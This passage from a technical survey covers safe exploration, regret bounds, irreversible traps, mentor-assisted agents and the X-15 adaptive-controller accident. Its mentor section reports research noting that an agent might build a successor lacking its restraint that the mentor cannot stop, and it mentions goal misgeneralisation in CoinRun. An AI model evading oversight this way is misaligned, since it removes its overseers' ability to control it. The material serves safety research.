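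Adding more models to the plausible set can't help the agent, since its policy has to be safe under each of them. If θ can take any value from 0 to 1, the agent must also protect a slightly worn device, which is harder to tell from a healthy one. With θ = 0.1 as the alternative, the simple bound rises from 294 to 428. In long runs, the best choice of alternative brings the bound close to half the oracle's reward.

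The theorem doesn't imply that the agent can succeed when I is large. There might be an informative policy for each alternative but no single policy that is informative about all of them. Even if the agent identifies the right model, it might have no safe way to reach the operation that suits that model.

### Regulating a linear system

The headroom device is unusual in that its reward simply grows with the input. Saligrama proves a similar result for a linear system with quadratic costs, the kind of problem in which regret need only grow as √T when there is no safety limit. The state follows

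x(t+1) = ρ·x(t) + w − p(t)

where w is a constant push and the input p counteracts it. A second input, q, has no effect on x. One of the two inputs uses up a hidden safety margin, and the agent doesn't know which. It sees x exactly, along with a noisy reading of whichever input is using the margin. The cost of each step is x² + λ·(p² + q²).

Suppose q is the input that uses the margin. The oracle can then apply p = w at every step, which brings x to zero. An agent that must allow for the possibility that p uses the margin has to keep the sum of p over the entire run within the margin, so it leaves x close to its resting value, w/(1 − ρ), almost all the time. It can't find out which input uses the margin by testing q, because q may be the one that does.

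With ρ = 0.5 and every other constant equal to 1, x stays near 2 and the agent's loss is about 4 per step, while the oracle's is at most 1. The agent can collect at most about 1 nat of information, and the theorem gives a regret of at least 0.55 per step in long runs.

In this version the inputs can't be negative, because the agent might otherwise restore the margin by reversing an input. Saligrama therefore adds a second version that allows inputs of either sign, in which the margin falls with the square of the active input. Reversing the input then uses more margin, and regret still grows in proportion to T. Seeing x perfectly doesn't help in either version, because x responds in the same way whichever input is using the margin.

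Even a slight chance of a side effect can keep the agent from learning enough through safe tests. Suppose the agent knows that q uses the margin but suspects that p also does so at 1% of q's rate. In a run of 10,000 steps with a margin of 1, the agent must then keep the sum of p below 100, while the oracle's sum would be about 10,000. The agent's tests of p would yield at most 0.005 nats of information. Saligrama proves that a suspected side effect of this kind can make the agent lose almost the entire benefit of regulation in long runs, even if its suspected size shrinks as 1/√T.

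Other researchers have proved much better results for safe linear control. In *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026) achieve regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for systems with several states and inputs. Each limit must hold at every step with at least a chosen probability. Their algorithm computes an optimistic plan, then shifts it towards a known safe rule until it passes a safety check.

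The two results are compatible because their assumptions differ. Hutchinson and colleagues assume that random disturbances affect every state variable and that the agent starts with a control rule that satisfies the limits with some margin. Their limits apply to the state and inputs at each step, so an experiment doesn't use up a stock that the agent can't replace. In *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Schiffer and Janson (2025) also reached √T for systems with one state and one input. Saligrama notes that in their problem the safety limit itself can produce useful variation in the state.

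### Other limits on safe learning

Regret can grow in proportion to T even when the agent can repeat its safe experiments forever. Sridharan and Yoo (2024) showed this earlier in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, for an agent that must satisfy an unknown constraint in every round and sees only noisy measurements of it. Suppose the agent knows the exact value of the constraint for every action in its safe set, but each action outside the set is still unsafe under some model that fits this knowledge. The agent can then never expand the set. If the best action in the set is worse than the best truly safe action by c, regret is at least c·T.

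In their simplest example, the constraint is linear and the only action the agent knows to be safe is zero. Every model gives the same value at zero, so repeating that action tells the agent nothing about which model is correct. With the headroom device, safe inputs do distinguish the models, but the agent runs out of headroom before it has applied enough of them.

Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, study an agent that starts with a small budget, adds each reward to it and must stop if it reaches zero. They proved that for every policy there is some problem on which another policy earns more by an amount proportional to the number of steps, T. Early mistakes matter so much because they raise the chance of ruin. Suppose the budget is 3 and the agent has two options, one that gives +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, and one that gives +1 or −1 with equal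 probability. Always choosing the first leads to ruin with probability 29.6%. Trying the second once and then switching to the first raises this to 32.1%. That single trial reduces expected reward by about 49 over 10,000 steps, and by about ten times as much over 100,000 steps.

Results for other notions of safety are similar. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) defines safety as never falling far behind a fixed baseline. It recounts that if an agent sees only the results of its own choices and keeps its regret against one option constant, its regret against others is proportional to T in the worst case. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (2021) gives a milder bound for an agent that only has to find the best safe option. The agent needs the usual number of samples, plus more to locate the safety threshold.

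### Using partial evidence to shorten a list

When several faults are possible, evidence too weak to identify the true one may still help an agent. Saligrama considers a system in which one of M components is deteriorating. The agent has N steps before that component reaches its limit, and it can inspect one component at each step. The reading averages μ for the faulty component and zero for the others. At the deadline, the agent lists the components it suspects and protects all of them, which reduces its reward per step to one divided by the length of the list. If the list omits the faulty component, the system fails.

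When errors must be rare, narrowing M suspects to L takes at least about ln(M/L) nats of information. Going from eight suspects to four therefore takes at least about 0.7 nats, and from eight to one at least about 2.1. A safe method may need far more.

Saligrama's method drops a suspect component only when the readings are 1/η times more likely if the component is sound than if it is faulty. This keeps the probability of ever dropping the faulty component below η, however the agent chooses its inspections. The simulation used eight components, μ = 2.5, noise of variance 1, a run of 1,000 steps and an allowed risk η of one in a million. Clearing a sound component then takes 13.8 nats of evidence, and each inspection provides 3.1 on average, so the agent needs four or five inspections per component. With N = 36 inspections, it has an average of 4.5 per component.

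| Controller | Average reward per step |
|---|---|
| Protects all eight components | 0.157 |
| Protects the shortened list | 0.389 |
| Knows the faulty component | 1 |

The shortened list contained 3.6 components on average and closed 27.6% of the gap between the first controller and the oracle. In 10.6% of the 100,000 trials it identified the faulty component exactly, and in 88.9% it ruled out some but not all of the sound components. The agent never dropped the faulty component from the list.

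The gain depends on whether the agent gives up less by guarding against a few suspected models than by guarding against all of them. An agent deciding whether a device is healthy or worn has no intermediate option, because its list can contain only both models or one.

### Changing the sensor, the headroom or the limit

A different sensor can remove the obstacle without any change to the device. The original sensor responds only while the agent is applying an input. Saligrama compares it with another noisy sensor, which measures the remaining headroom. After a single input of 1, a worn device has no headroom and a healthy one still has 1. In the earlier example, each later reading adds half a nat even if the agent does nothing. The agent reaches 13.8 nats after about 28 readings on average and can then run a healthy device at full strength for the remaining 970 or so steps.

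If the device turns out to be worn, the agent has used all the headroom on this test and earned a reward of 1 instead of 31.6. A weaker input uses only half the headroom, but the agent then needs about 110 readings.

Headroom that recovers also helps. In another of Saligrama's examples, the headroom starts at 2 and regains b at each step, up to a maximum of 2. The available evidence is then 1 + b·T/2 nats. Over 1,000 steps, b = 0.01 gives 6 nats, which is too little for an agent that waits for 13.8 nats before it commits. With b = 0.1, 51 nats are available, and the agent would spend about 27% of the run waiting. Over 10,000 steps that share falls below 4%, because the available evidence grows in proportion to T and the requirement grows only as log T. These shares are ratios of evidence needed to evidence available, so they only approximate the regret.

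A third possibility is to permit some violations. The theorem relies on commitment being rare under the alternative, which a violation budget does not guarantee. Sridharan and Yoo show that if only the total constraint value over a run has to be small, an agent can treat any action that might be safe as allowed, and the obstacle disappears. However, a very safe round can then offset a dangerous one.

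Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, add up only the violations, so safe rounds cannot offset them. Their method also tries actions that might be safe. Its regret grows only as log² T, and so does the total violation beyond any fixed tolerance. The total of all violations, however small, grows roughly as √T. They prove that no method can keep both regret and total violation below order √T on every problem, including problems that would be easy if the constraints were known. They justify tolerating violations by arguing that many limits are less sharp than they look. In a drug trial, for example, a side effect slightly above the permitted level may make no practical difference to the patient.

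For the headroom device, the tolerance would have to be very large, because collecting 13.8 nats takes 28 steps at full strength, which would use 28 times a worn device's headroom. Accepting a higher probability of failure helps only a little. Even if the agent is allowed to ruin 5% of worn devices, the best test on half a nat of data clears only about 26% of healthy ones.

### Braking tests that the agent can repeat

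Saligrama also gives conditions under which a safe agent can learn enough. In the example, a vehicle repeatedly approaches a wall from a distance D. The agent doesn't know the vehicle's braking efficiency θ, which is its deceleration under full braking. In each episode the agent chooses the entry speed, which is also its reward, then brakes fully and takes a noisy measurement of the deceleration. The vehicle then returns to the start.

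The vehicle stops in time if its entry speed is at most √(2·D·θ). The agent uses the lower end of its confidence interval for θ in this formula, so it is safe whenever the interval contains the true value. Braking keeps the vehicle safe and also provides a measurement of θ, so the interval narrows with every episode.

After t episodes, the error in θ is of order √(log T / t), and the lost speed is proportional to the error. Adding these losses over T episodes gives regret of order √(T·log T). The proof requires that:

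- θ is the same in every episode;
- a cautious experiment is safe and returns the system to a common starting state;
- the experiments keep providing information, including the first;
- the loss from underestimating θ shrinks as the error does;
- rewards are bounded.

It also requires that θ is a single number and that the agent knows a low value is the cautious choice.

In the simulation, D was 1, θ was 1, and the agent knew only that θ was between 0.5 and 1.5. The measurement noise had a standard deviation of 0.3. An agent that always assumed the worst case would enter at a speed of 1, while the oracle would enter at 1.41. If the estimate of θ equals its true value, Saligrama's formula gives an entry speed of about 1.27 after 100 episodes and 1.37 after 1,000. The agent never hit the wall in 20,000 simulated runs of 5,000 episodes each.

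A certainty-equivalent controller does badly on the same task. It enters at the highest speed that would be safe if its estimate were exact, and half of all estimates are too high. More data make the overshoot smaller but no less likely, so each episode still has a 50% chance of a violation. The probability of at least one violation by the eleventh episode is 82%. At a safety limit, an overestimate of any size causes a violation, whereas in the tank without a limit, overestimates and underestimates of similar size did similarly little harm.

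### When the brakes can weaken again

The recovery result depends heavily on θ staying fixed. Suppose the agent has completed 1,000 episodes and uses 0.94 as its lower limit for θ. If the brakes then weaken from 1 to 0.9, the vehicle needs a distance of about 1.04 to stop and hits the wall. The agent first measures the weaker brakes during that same episode.

If the brakes might weaken to 0.5 before any episode, an agent that enters faster than 1 is always assuming that they haven't just done so. No number of measurements from earlier episodes can justify that assumption. A uniformly safe agent would have to enter at about 1 every time, losing 0.41 per episode for as long as the brakes stay good, so regret would again grow in proportion to T. Saligrama leaves changing environments open and says that they need additional arguments.

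If the agent knew a bound on how fast the brakes can weaken, it could recover part of the loss. Suppose θ is near 1 and can fall by at most 0.001 per episode. The agent can then average roughly its last 150 measurements and allow for both noise and drift with a margin of about 0.23, which gives an entry speed of about 1.24. Because of the drift, further episodes don't shrink the margin.

The agent has even less time if a headroom device can become worn during a run. At full strength, the device would use all its headroom in the first step after the change and overheat in the second, when the agent has seen only one observation, which provides half a nat of evidence. The vehicle can do better if it can test its brakes at low speed before each approach. Several such tests could provide the evidence in time, as long as the brakes can't weaken between the tests and the approach.

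## Irreversible mistakes and the choice to ask for help

An agent that can't learn enough from safe experiments may be able to ask someone who knows more. Asking for help matters most when a wrong action can lead to a trap, a state from which the agent can never regain good performance. A car crash and an overflow that ruins the tank are both traps. In Saligrama's sense, commitment means accepting the risk of a trap.

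### Why most guarantees assume there are no traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. An agent earns 1 per step as long as it chooses action A, but if it ever chooses B, it earns 0 forever. In a second environment, A and B swap roles. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has no evidence before its first action, and a wrong first action forfeits all later reward. If it chooses A first with probability p, its expected regret over T steps is about (1 − p)·T in one environment and p·T in the other, so at least one of them is T/2 or more.

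*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) surveys several ways researchers get around the problem of irreversible mistakes. Many researchers assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, or that someone resets it at regular intervals. Others compare the agent only with the best anyone could do from its present state. By that standard, an agent in a trap performs perfectly, because its actions no longer affect the outcome.

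Whether a state is a trap can also depend on who is nearby. A robot arm that has pushed an object off a table is stuck only until a person puts the object back. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that learns to avoid such states and requests help if it enters one. The algorithm needed less intervention than existing methods. However, asking for help after a mistake works only if someone can repair the damage.

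### The argument that full exploration ends in ruin

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider an agent that eventually acts optimally in every environment it might face. "Eventually optimal" means that its expected future reward converges to the best achievable from its current position, so the standard forgives past mistakes. The argument runs as follows:

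1. The agent is eventually optimal in every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.
2. In the true environment, no course of action brings rewards close to the maximum forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption.
3. For any plan and any recurring situation, some computable environment matches the true one until the agent has carried out the plan n times in that situation, and then pays the maximum reward forever.
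4. An agent that stopped after n − 1 tries would never find out that it wasn't in that environment. To be eventually optimal there too, it has to keep trying every plan in every recurring situation.
5. If some plan always has at least a fixed chance ε of destroying the agent, endless tries make destruction certain.

With ε at 1%, the agent has only a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 tries. It can escape destruction only if the opportunities for it stop arising, and Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. They reason that an advanced agent in the real world would normally have some way to destroy itself, so an agent that has lost every way to do so has lost much of its ability.

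### How much the premises demand

The argument works only if the class of environments is very broad. Suppose instead that an agent knows its tank's gain is constant and either 1 or −1. The agent can determine the sign with a few clear tests, and none of the environments it considers possible gives a reward for the thousandth repetition, so the argument fails at the third step.

An agent that must allow for unannounced changes has to consider environments similar to those that change their behaviour after the nth try, contrived as these may seem. If someone might repair a broken valve at any time, no number of failed tries shows that the next one will fail. If the agent knows a limit on how the rules can change, it can rule out some of these environments.

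The No Heaven assumption is fairly mild, because it allows the agent to receive maximum rewards infinitely often, as long as they don't fill most of the period the agent cares about. Three known agents that meet the optimality standard try everything even when the assumption is false.

The last step assumes that the chance of destruction doesn't shrink from one try to the next. If the nth try instead carried a risk of 1%/n², the total risk over all tries would be less than 1.7%. The word "incapacitated" is also open to question. Cohen and colleagues accept that it doesn't fit a chess program that can't destroy itself, and a tank with a good overflow pipe is no less useful because it can't flood. Finally, the theorem concerns an endless run and sets no time by which the disaster must happen, so it doesn't show that an agent will fail in its first thousand steps.

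The simplest way to free an agent from having to try everything is to stop requiring that it eventually act optimally. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent with one action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and another that gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 afterwards. The agent believes there is a 50% chance that this date will never come, and it values reward at each step 10% less than at the step before. Trying the second action once at the start raises its expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed try at step 100, another try has an expected value of at most 0.46, less than the 0.5 from the first action, so the agent stops exploring and may miss a better reward forever. Whether such an agent avoids traps depends on its initial beliefs.

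Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, a person or trusted policy that can choose actions for it. Mentee defers more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In a simulated 10 × 10 grid with hidden traps, the mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than its mentor and the three agents that explore everything.

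### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Mentee can still enter a trap while pursuing reward on its own. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address this with an agent that plans for the worst of its plausible models. It keeps its most probable models, adding them in order until their total probability exceeds a fraction β. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst of these models.

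Suppose the agent controlling the tank assigns 90% probability to a normal valve, 8% to a weak one and 2% to a reversed one. With β = 0.95, it keeps the first two models and ignores the reversed one. With β = 0.99, it keeps all three.

Cohen and Hutter's agent defers to a mentor if its own worst-case reward is zero. It also draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and defers if, under these models, the mentor would do better than the agent by more than a random margin. They proved that the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the probability of deferring falls to zero.

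Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. The agent's models include a doomsday copy of the true model, which is identical until the event happens and then pays zero forever. No data collected before the event can separate the two. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps the doomsday copy, so its worst-case reward for causing the event is zero. It chooses something else or defers. The probability that it ever causes the event before the mentor does is at most

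(1 − β) / (c·w)

where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the probability of the doomsday copy relative to it. If w is 1% and c is 10%, keeping this risk below 1% takes a β of 0.99999. If the mentor first runs the system long enough to raise w to 50%, a β of 0.9995 is enough.

This reverses the earlier argument about exploration. In both cases the agent can't rule out that the world will change after some action. The exploring agent takes the action in case the change is good, while the cautious agent holds back in case it is bad.

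The mentor must never cause the catastrophe, but doesn't have to recognise it. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions because it is complex and unfamiliar, yet fail to spot the danger when a machine proposes the same sequence. Nobody has to define the catastrophe for the agent either. But the results don't bound how long the agent will take to perform well, and the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models. The theorem also offers little protection against a hidden change, because if the valve has reversed, the agent may flood the tank with a correction it has made many times before.

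*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent allows for rewards as low as −L. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. With L = 100, a 2% chance of losing 100 at every future step is enough to trigger the handover, and with L = 1,000, about a 0.2% chance of losing 1,000 is enough.

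The agent also follows mentors at random times, for a total of about T^(2/3) steps in a run of T, up to a logarithmic factor. The number of steps on which it falls noticeably short of the best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). If L is large enough, the agent never causes a given simple event before a mentor does, but each extra bit needed to describe the event doubles the required L. The method blocks beneficial novelties along with harmful ones, and no computer can run it exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor that lacks its restraint and that the mentor might be unable to stop.

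### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

In a small enough world, an agent can learn what its adviser would do in every state. Kosoy's agent acts alone only when its adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis the agent still considers. The proof assumes that the adviser never enters a trap and has at least a minimum chance of choosing the best action. It also requires a finite number of states and hypotheses, but most real agents never see exactly the same state twice.

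*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) allows infinitely many situations. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never observes these probabilities, and their product is its chance of surviving the whole run. The agent can ask a mentor, who shows it what to do.

Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps will almost certainly cause a catastrophe in a long run, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into small sections, and advice about one section is no use in the others. With 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, an agent that guesses in the remaining sections has about a 0.001% chance of avoiding catastrophe over a million steps, although no single wrong action has more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing one.

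The agent can do much better if the mentor follows a rule from a known family that ordinary learning methods can handle. Plaut and colleagues also assume *local generalisation*, meaning that advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L·‖s − s′‖

Here m(s) is the mentor's action in state s, μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and L is now a constant that limits how fast old advice loses value with distance.

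The agent uses a standard learning algorithm to predict the mentor's action. It looks through the states where it asked for help because they were unfamiliar, and finds the most similar one in which the mentor took the predicted action. If that state is more than a distance ε away, the agent asks the mentor for help. It also asks occasionally at random, which improves its predictions. Because the agent acts alone only when such a state is within ε, each wrong prediction adds at most L·ε to the risk. With L = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, twenty wrong predictions would add at most 2 percentage points.

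The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to agents that also have to earn reward in a world with traps and no resets. Regret here compares separate runs by the agent and the mentor from the same starting state, so an agent that falls into a trap is charged for everything it loses afterwards. Apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than

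T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. The average regret and the share of steps with a question therefore both shrink towards zero.

The share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls very slowly when n, the number of dimensions, is large. Ignoring the constants, the agent would ask about 32,000 questions in a million steps with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten. With ten dimensions, the share would take about 10⁴⁴ steps to fall to 1%. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could reduce the number of questions. The agent also needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are, a requirement they compare to the unsolved problem of reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs.

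### The price of a question, a test and a shutdown

These results are about the number of questions asked, under the assumption that answers arrive at once. In practice, a question is a probe that doesn't disturb the system directly, but it takes the supervisor's attention, and harm can occur before the answer arrives.

Suppose the tank's gain is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The agent can test the valve with an input of 2σ, ask its supervisor for the sign and apply no input until the answer comes, or shut the tank down. In units of σ², an overflow costs 100,000, the supervisor's attention 50 and a shutdown 1,000. The table shows how much higher each option's expected cost is than that of an agent that already knows the sign. For simplicity, it assumes the test always reveals the correct sign, though noise would mislead the agent about 2% of the time.

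| Water level | Test | Ask, answer in 1 step | Ask, answer in 10 steps | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 8 | 54 | about 900 | 1,000 |
| 6σ | 1,180 | 89 | about 16,000 | 1,000 |
| 8σ | about 25,000 | 2,400 | about 43,000 | 1,000 |

The test is least risky near the middle. At 6σ it has a 1.1% chance of causing an overflow, so a quick answer to a request for help is worth far more than the attention it takes. Halving the test input would cut that risk to 0.07%, but noise would then mislead the agent about one time in six. If the answer takes ten steps, shutting down is better than testing or waiting. At 8σ, waiting even one step is too dangerous.

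It may be impossible to assign a numerical value to an irreversible loss. The designer can instead cap the probability of overflow, say at 1 in 10,000. The agent could then still test at 2σ, but at 6σ it could only ask for a quick answer or shut down, and at 8σ it would have to shut down.

### When asking fails

The mentor may not know the new dynamics either. The guarantees are relative to the mentor's performance, so an agent can match its mentor perfectly while both work the valve the wrong way. At 6σ, following wrong advice would overflow the tank about 80% of the time. Once the chance of wrong advice exceeds about 1%, shutting down is better than asking.

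A mentor who is safe when acting alone may also be unsafe when taking over from the agent. Ebtekar and Cohen note that each mentor inherits the results of other policies' actions. An operator who always keeps a tank's level near the middle may have no experience of rescuing a tank at 8σ.

The agent may never ask for help because it hasn't noticed the change. A level of 6σ looks the same after the valve reverses as it did before, so the agent already has advice for a nearly identical state, and the familiarity rule lets it act alone. Local generalisation no longer holds, because the same level now requires the opposite input. Adding the valve's recent response to the state description would make the change visible, but only after the agent had used the valve. If old advice expired, the agent would ask again even without signs of a change, but many of its questions would be unnecessary.

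Trained agents can also fail to recognize when they need help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied agents in CoinRun, a video game where the intended goal is to reach a coin, but agents can learn a different goal that matches it only during training. Asking for help consistently improved performance, but methods that relied on the agent's internal state asked only after mistakes had occurred. The internal state didn't seem to represent the coin at all, so these methods didn't detect when the coin mattered.

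### When stopping is unsafe

If no mentor is available, an agent might decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that sees a new situation in each round and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy. The policy's reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well in familiar situations, and its reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar.

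One proof shows that an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. The same work proposes an algorithm that acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and only if its evidence doesn't show that acting is harmful. Its average regret shrinks towards zero for any fixed distribution of situations. But if every situation is far from familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret shrinks towards zero, because abstaining teaches the agent nothing and acting may be disastrous.

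In the model, abstaining is always safe, but in the tank neither an idle valve nor a shutdown guarantees safety. If the shutdown at 8σ had a 2% chance of failing and causing an overflow, its expected cost would rise from 1,000 to 3,000, more than the 2,400 for a one-step question. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a driverless car that stops to ask for help may block the road.

It can also be unsafe for a software agent to stop halfway through a task. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that an agent with tools may make errors that can't be undone, such as deleting a record, sending a message or completing a payment. An early irreversible action also limits what can be corrected later. An agent that cancels a booking and then stops because it is unsure which replacement to buy leaves its user without a booking. It would have done better to ask before cancelling.

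## Aircraft, driverless cars and language-model agents facing changed conditions

Much of the early work on adaptive control, from about 1950 to 1970, was for aircraft. Åström describes the approach of the time as "Develop an idea, hack a system and fly it!" An aircraft's controller has to keep acting while it learns.

### The X-15 and its self-adjusting controller

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968. Its dynamics changed greatly on every high flight, because its control surfaces had almost no effect in thin air and quickly became effective again as it descended. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96.

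The MH-96 adjusted its feedback strength (k in the running example) without estimating how well the control surfaces worked (b). According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it raised k until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and then kept adjusting k to hold the oscillation below a set size. This corresponds to keeping b·k just under 2, the value at which the tank's feedback becomes unstable. The oscillation was a small, permanent probe, because its size indicated how close the loop was to instability.

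The controller flew 65 times, and NASA considered the X-15-3 superior to the other two aircraft for flights out of the atmosphere. But electrical noise, turbulence and the pilot's own commands could resemble the oscillation it measured, and the controller then lowered k unnecessarily. Large, rapid commands could saturate the electronics and hide the real oscillation, so k rose past the stable limit. Pilots also generally didn't notice when an electronic component failed, partly because the controller compensated for the failure.

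On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timeline. One minute after launch, a motor in a wingtip experiment began arcing, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights but continued with the planned manoeuvres, and the aircraft began to drift slowly to the right. Ground control told him he was in "real good shape", and 36 seconds later he reported a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began an oscillation that drove the control surfaces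 back and forth to their limits at their maximum speed. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that.

### What caused the X-15 accident

Researchers disagree about how the electrical disturbance led to the spin. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and its controller in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. They represented the disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, entered a spin and developed the controller oscillation. They concluded that a sudden change in the actuators could have taken the dynamics too far from those the designers had assumed.

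The 80% figure is an assumption, though, and the simulation didn't reproduce everything. One of the planned manoeuvres was excessive only in the real flight, and only the real aircraft recovered from its spin. Barshi and colleagues describe different problems, including faulty instrument readings, dampers that disengaged, and intermittent control from the small rockets that steered the aircraft in thin air.

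The pilot's role is also disputed. The original accident board speculated that Adams had been prone to spatial disorientation, in which a pilot loses track of the aircraft's position or motion. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that this had affected his flying during the climb or the manoeuvres. They put more weight on the failure to test the experiment's motor in high-altitude conditions, and on the lack of any warning to Adams, from the aircraft's systems as designed or from ground control, that his controls and instruments might be unreliable. Adams used one cockpit instrument in two modes, and he seems to have mistaken one mode for the other.

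They attribute the oscillation that destroyed the aircraft to the MH-96 controller, and they think Adams would probably have prevented it by switching the controller off when he took manual control.

The accident is good evidence for holding back after an unexplained fault, at least while a safe way to stop is available. Barshi and colleagues judge that the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission when it had clear signs of trouble. NASA (2015) adds that poor communication kept the team from prioritizing a return to a safe state over the experiments.

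The accident provides less evidence about probing. The controller's small oscillation tested the stability of the control loop and couldn't have revealed a misread instrument or an error in heading. Dydek and colleagues found that a modern adaptive controller completed the manoeuvre in their simulation. They also say that such a controller would have made every X-15 flight safe, but the test doesn't support so broad a claim, because the controller's model explicitly allows for the fault they chose to simulate, a loss of control effectiveness.

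### Learning in flight with and without test inputs

*Development and Flight Testing of a Parameter Identification Algorithm for Reconfigurable Control*, by Ward, Monaco and Bodson, describes a later project that relied on passive learning. The project flew an F-16 fighter with a controller that estimated the aircraft's dynamics during flight. The software simulated the loss of an elevon, one of the two tail surfaces that control pitch and roll, by keeping it aligned with the airflow so that it produced almost no force.

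Ordinary flight gave the estimator poor data, because the surfaces hardly moved in steady flight and otherwise followed the aircraft's motion too closely. The researchers considered adding noise to the inputs, but their final design instead penalised estimates that departed from previous or expected values. This kept the estimate where it was unless the data were informative enough to outweigh the penalty.

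On one flight, small errors in the model drove the estimate of the tail's effect on pitch to zero, and the nose dropped sharply. The researchers then retuned the estimator and narrowed the estimate's permitted range to exclude zero. A true value of zero would have meant that both elevons had failed, which no controller could have recovered from.

The tests ended with a successful landing in a gusty crosswind with one elevon out of action. Passive learning was enough here, but the test was gentler than a real failure. The software introduced the fault over several seconds, and a separate monitor could return control to the standard F-16 system, which would have had both elevons available. After a real loss, the standard system would have had to fly the same damaged aircraft.

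In *Aircraft Fault Detection Using Real-Time Frequency Response Estimation*, Grauer applied test inputs to a small remotely piloted aircraft in 2015. For 40 seconds at a time, a computer added sums of sine waves to the pilot's stick and pedal commands, using about 10% of the available travel. Each control had its own set of frequencies, so the analysis could separate their effects. The estimates used only the last 20 seconds of data.

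In one run, the software froze one of the two tail surfaces after about nine seconds. The aircraft's response to pitch commands fell by about half, and the estimates took roughly 17 seconds to settle at new values. In another run, the software delayed the pilot's commands by 0.025 seconds at first and 0.075 seconds by the end. The aircraft's motion looked almost the same as in the healthy run, but a feedback controller could have lost nearly half its phase margin, a measure of how much extra delay a feedback loop can tolerate. The estimated margin fell from 47 to 26 degrees, and the tolerable delay fell from about 0.13 seconds to 0.07.

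Unlike in the tank, larger test inputs did not give better estimates, because the sine waves also caused a slow swing in airspeed that changed the dynamics during the measurement. When Grauer reduced the inputs by 30%, the variation in airspeed fell from 12% to 5%, and the estimates agreed better with a detailed analysis after the flight.

The estimates didn't feed into a controller, so the experiment showed detection but not recovery. Grauer also warns that an aircraft already out of control may change its motion too quickly for a test lasting 10 or 20 seconds. The X-15 had only 24 seconds between leaving its spin and breaking up. The method is better suited to problems that develop slowly in steady flight, such as ice building up on the wings.

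*Aircraft System Identification Approach for Control Surface Fault Diagnosis* (2026) applied five estimation methods to flight data with similar test inputs and a simulated stuck aileron, a wing surface that controls roll. The estimated effect of the stuck aileron immediately began moving towards zero, while the estimates for the healthy surfaces stayed near normal. A controller could use these estimates to recover by shifting control to the surfaces that still respond.

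### Robots that adapt as they work

Many learning robots adapt passively. In rapid motor adaptation (RMA), a common method, a neural network compresses the robot's recent movements into a short numerical summary of current conditions, which the control policy uses to choose actions. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) argues that such methods perform poorly under severe disturbances because they learn correlations between past movements and conditions without learning to predict what an action will do.

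In *RoboAda*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a different passive method on simulated robot arms. A pretrained policy turns camera images and an instruction into short sequences of commands. Camera images don't show that a joint is weak or an object is unusually heavy, so the policy plans as if nothing had changed. RoboAda corrects the policy's commands without changing the policy itself.

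After each sequence, a model trained on the healthy robot estimates which command would have produced the observed movement on that robot. If the arm moved half as far as intended, the answer is half the command. For each direction of movement, RoboAda then compares three explanations:

- nothing has changed;
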